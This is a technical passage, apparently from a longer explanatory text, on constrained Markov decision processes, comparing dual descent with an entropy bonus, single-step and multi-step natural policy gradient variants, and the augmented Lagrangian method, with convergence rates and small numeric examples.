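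Dual descent updates the multiplier μ in an outer loop and, for each value, solves an ordinary MDP with reward r − μc. This fails on the original problem because in the budget example every policy is optimal at μ = 1. The method therefore adds a small bonus for the entropy of the action probabilities. With a bonus weight of 0.1, the best policy in the example has d = 0.92 at μ = 0.95 and d = 0.5 at μ = 0.989. Because this policy changes smoothly with the multiplier, finding the right multiplier is enough to find the right policy.

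An objective that is strictly concave in λ has this property without a bonus, as in the entropy problem, which has a single maximum at μ = 0.847. The rest of the method depends on additive rewards. For a fixed multiplier, r − μc is a fixed reward, and the inner solver, a natural policy gradient method, uses action values that obey a Bellman recursion with the bonus included. The solver can therefore improve the policy in every state at once, even in states that the policy rarely visits, so the method does not need every state to be a possible starting state. With a concave f, the pseudo-reward would also change during the inner loop, and neither the recursion for a fixed reward nor the convergence rate built on it would apply.

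The version with a single inner step has the same dependence. *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* proves that the policy stays close to the best one for the current multiplier, because each natural gradient step reduces the error faster than the multiplier's slow changes add to it. With K inner steps per update, the exponent of 1/ε is 2 + 3/2ᴷ, which gives 3.5 for one step, 2.75 for two and 2.375 for three. The result extends to softmax policies with linear scores if the features keep the remaining approximation error below order ε⁴.

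The augmented Lagrangian method depends much less on additivity. Its pseudo-reward changes with the policy even when r and c are fixed, so its inner solver must already handle a changing reward. *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* analyzes the method in terms of the occupancy measure, where each subproblem is concave, and transfers the result back to the policy. The method needs about 1/ε² rounds, with the subproblems solved more and more accurately. On simulated control tasks with PPO as the inner solver, it performed about as well as two established safe reinforcement learning algorithms.

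Unlike a pure penalty, the augmented Lagrangian can reach the limit without an ever larger β, because the multiplier gradually replaces the penalty in enforcing the constraint. In the entropy problem with the cap of 0.3, suppose each round maximises f − (β/2)[g + μ/β]₊² and then replaces μ with max(0, μ + βg). With β = 20 and μ starting at 0, the excess over the cap falls from 0.034 after the first round to 0.006 after the second and 0.001 after the third, while μ rises to 0.84. A pure penalty would need a β of about 350 for the same excess. The example has a concave objective, but the published proof covers only linear rewards and costs.
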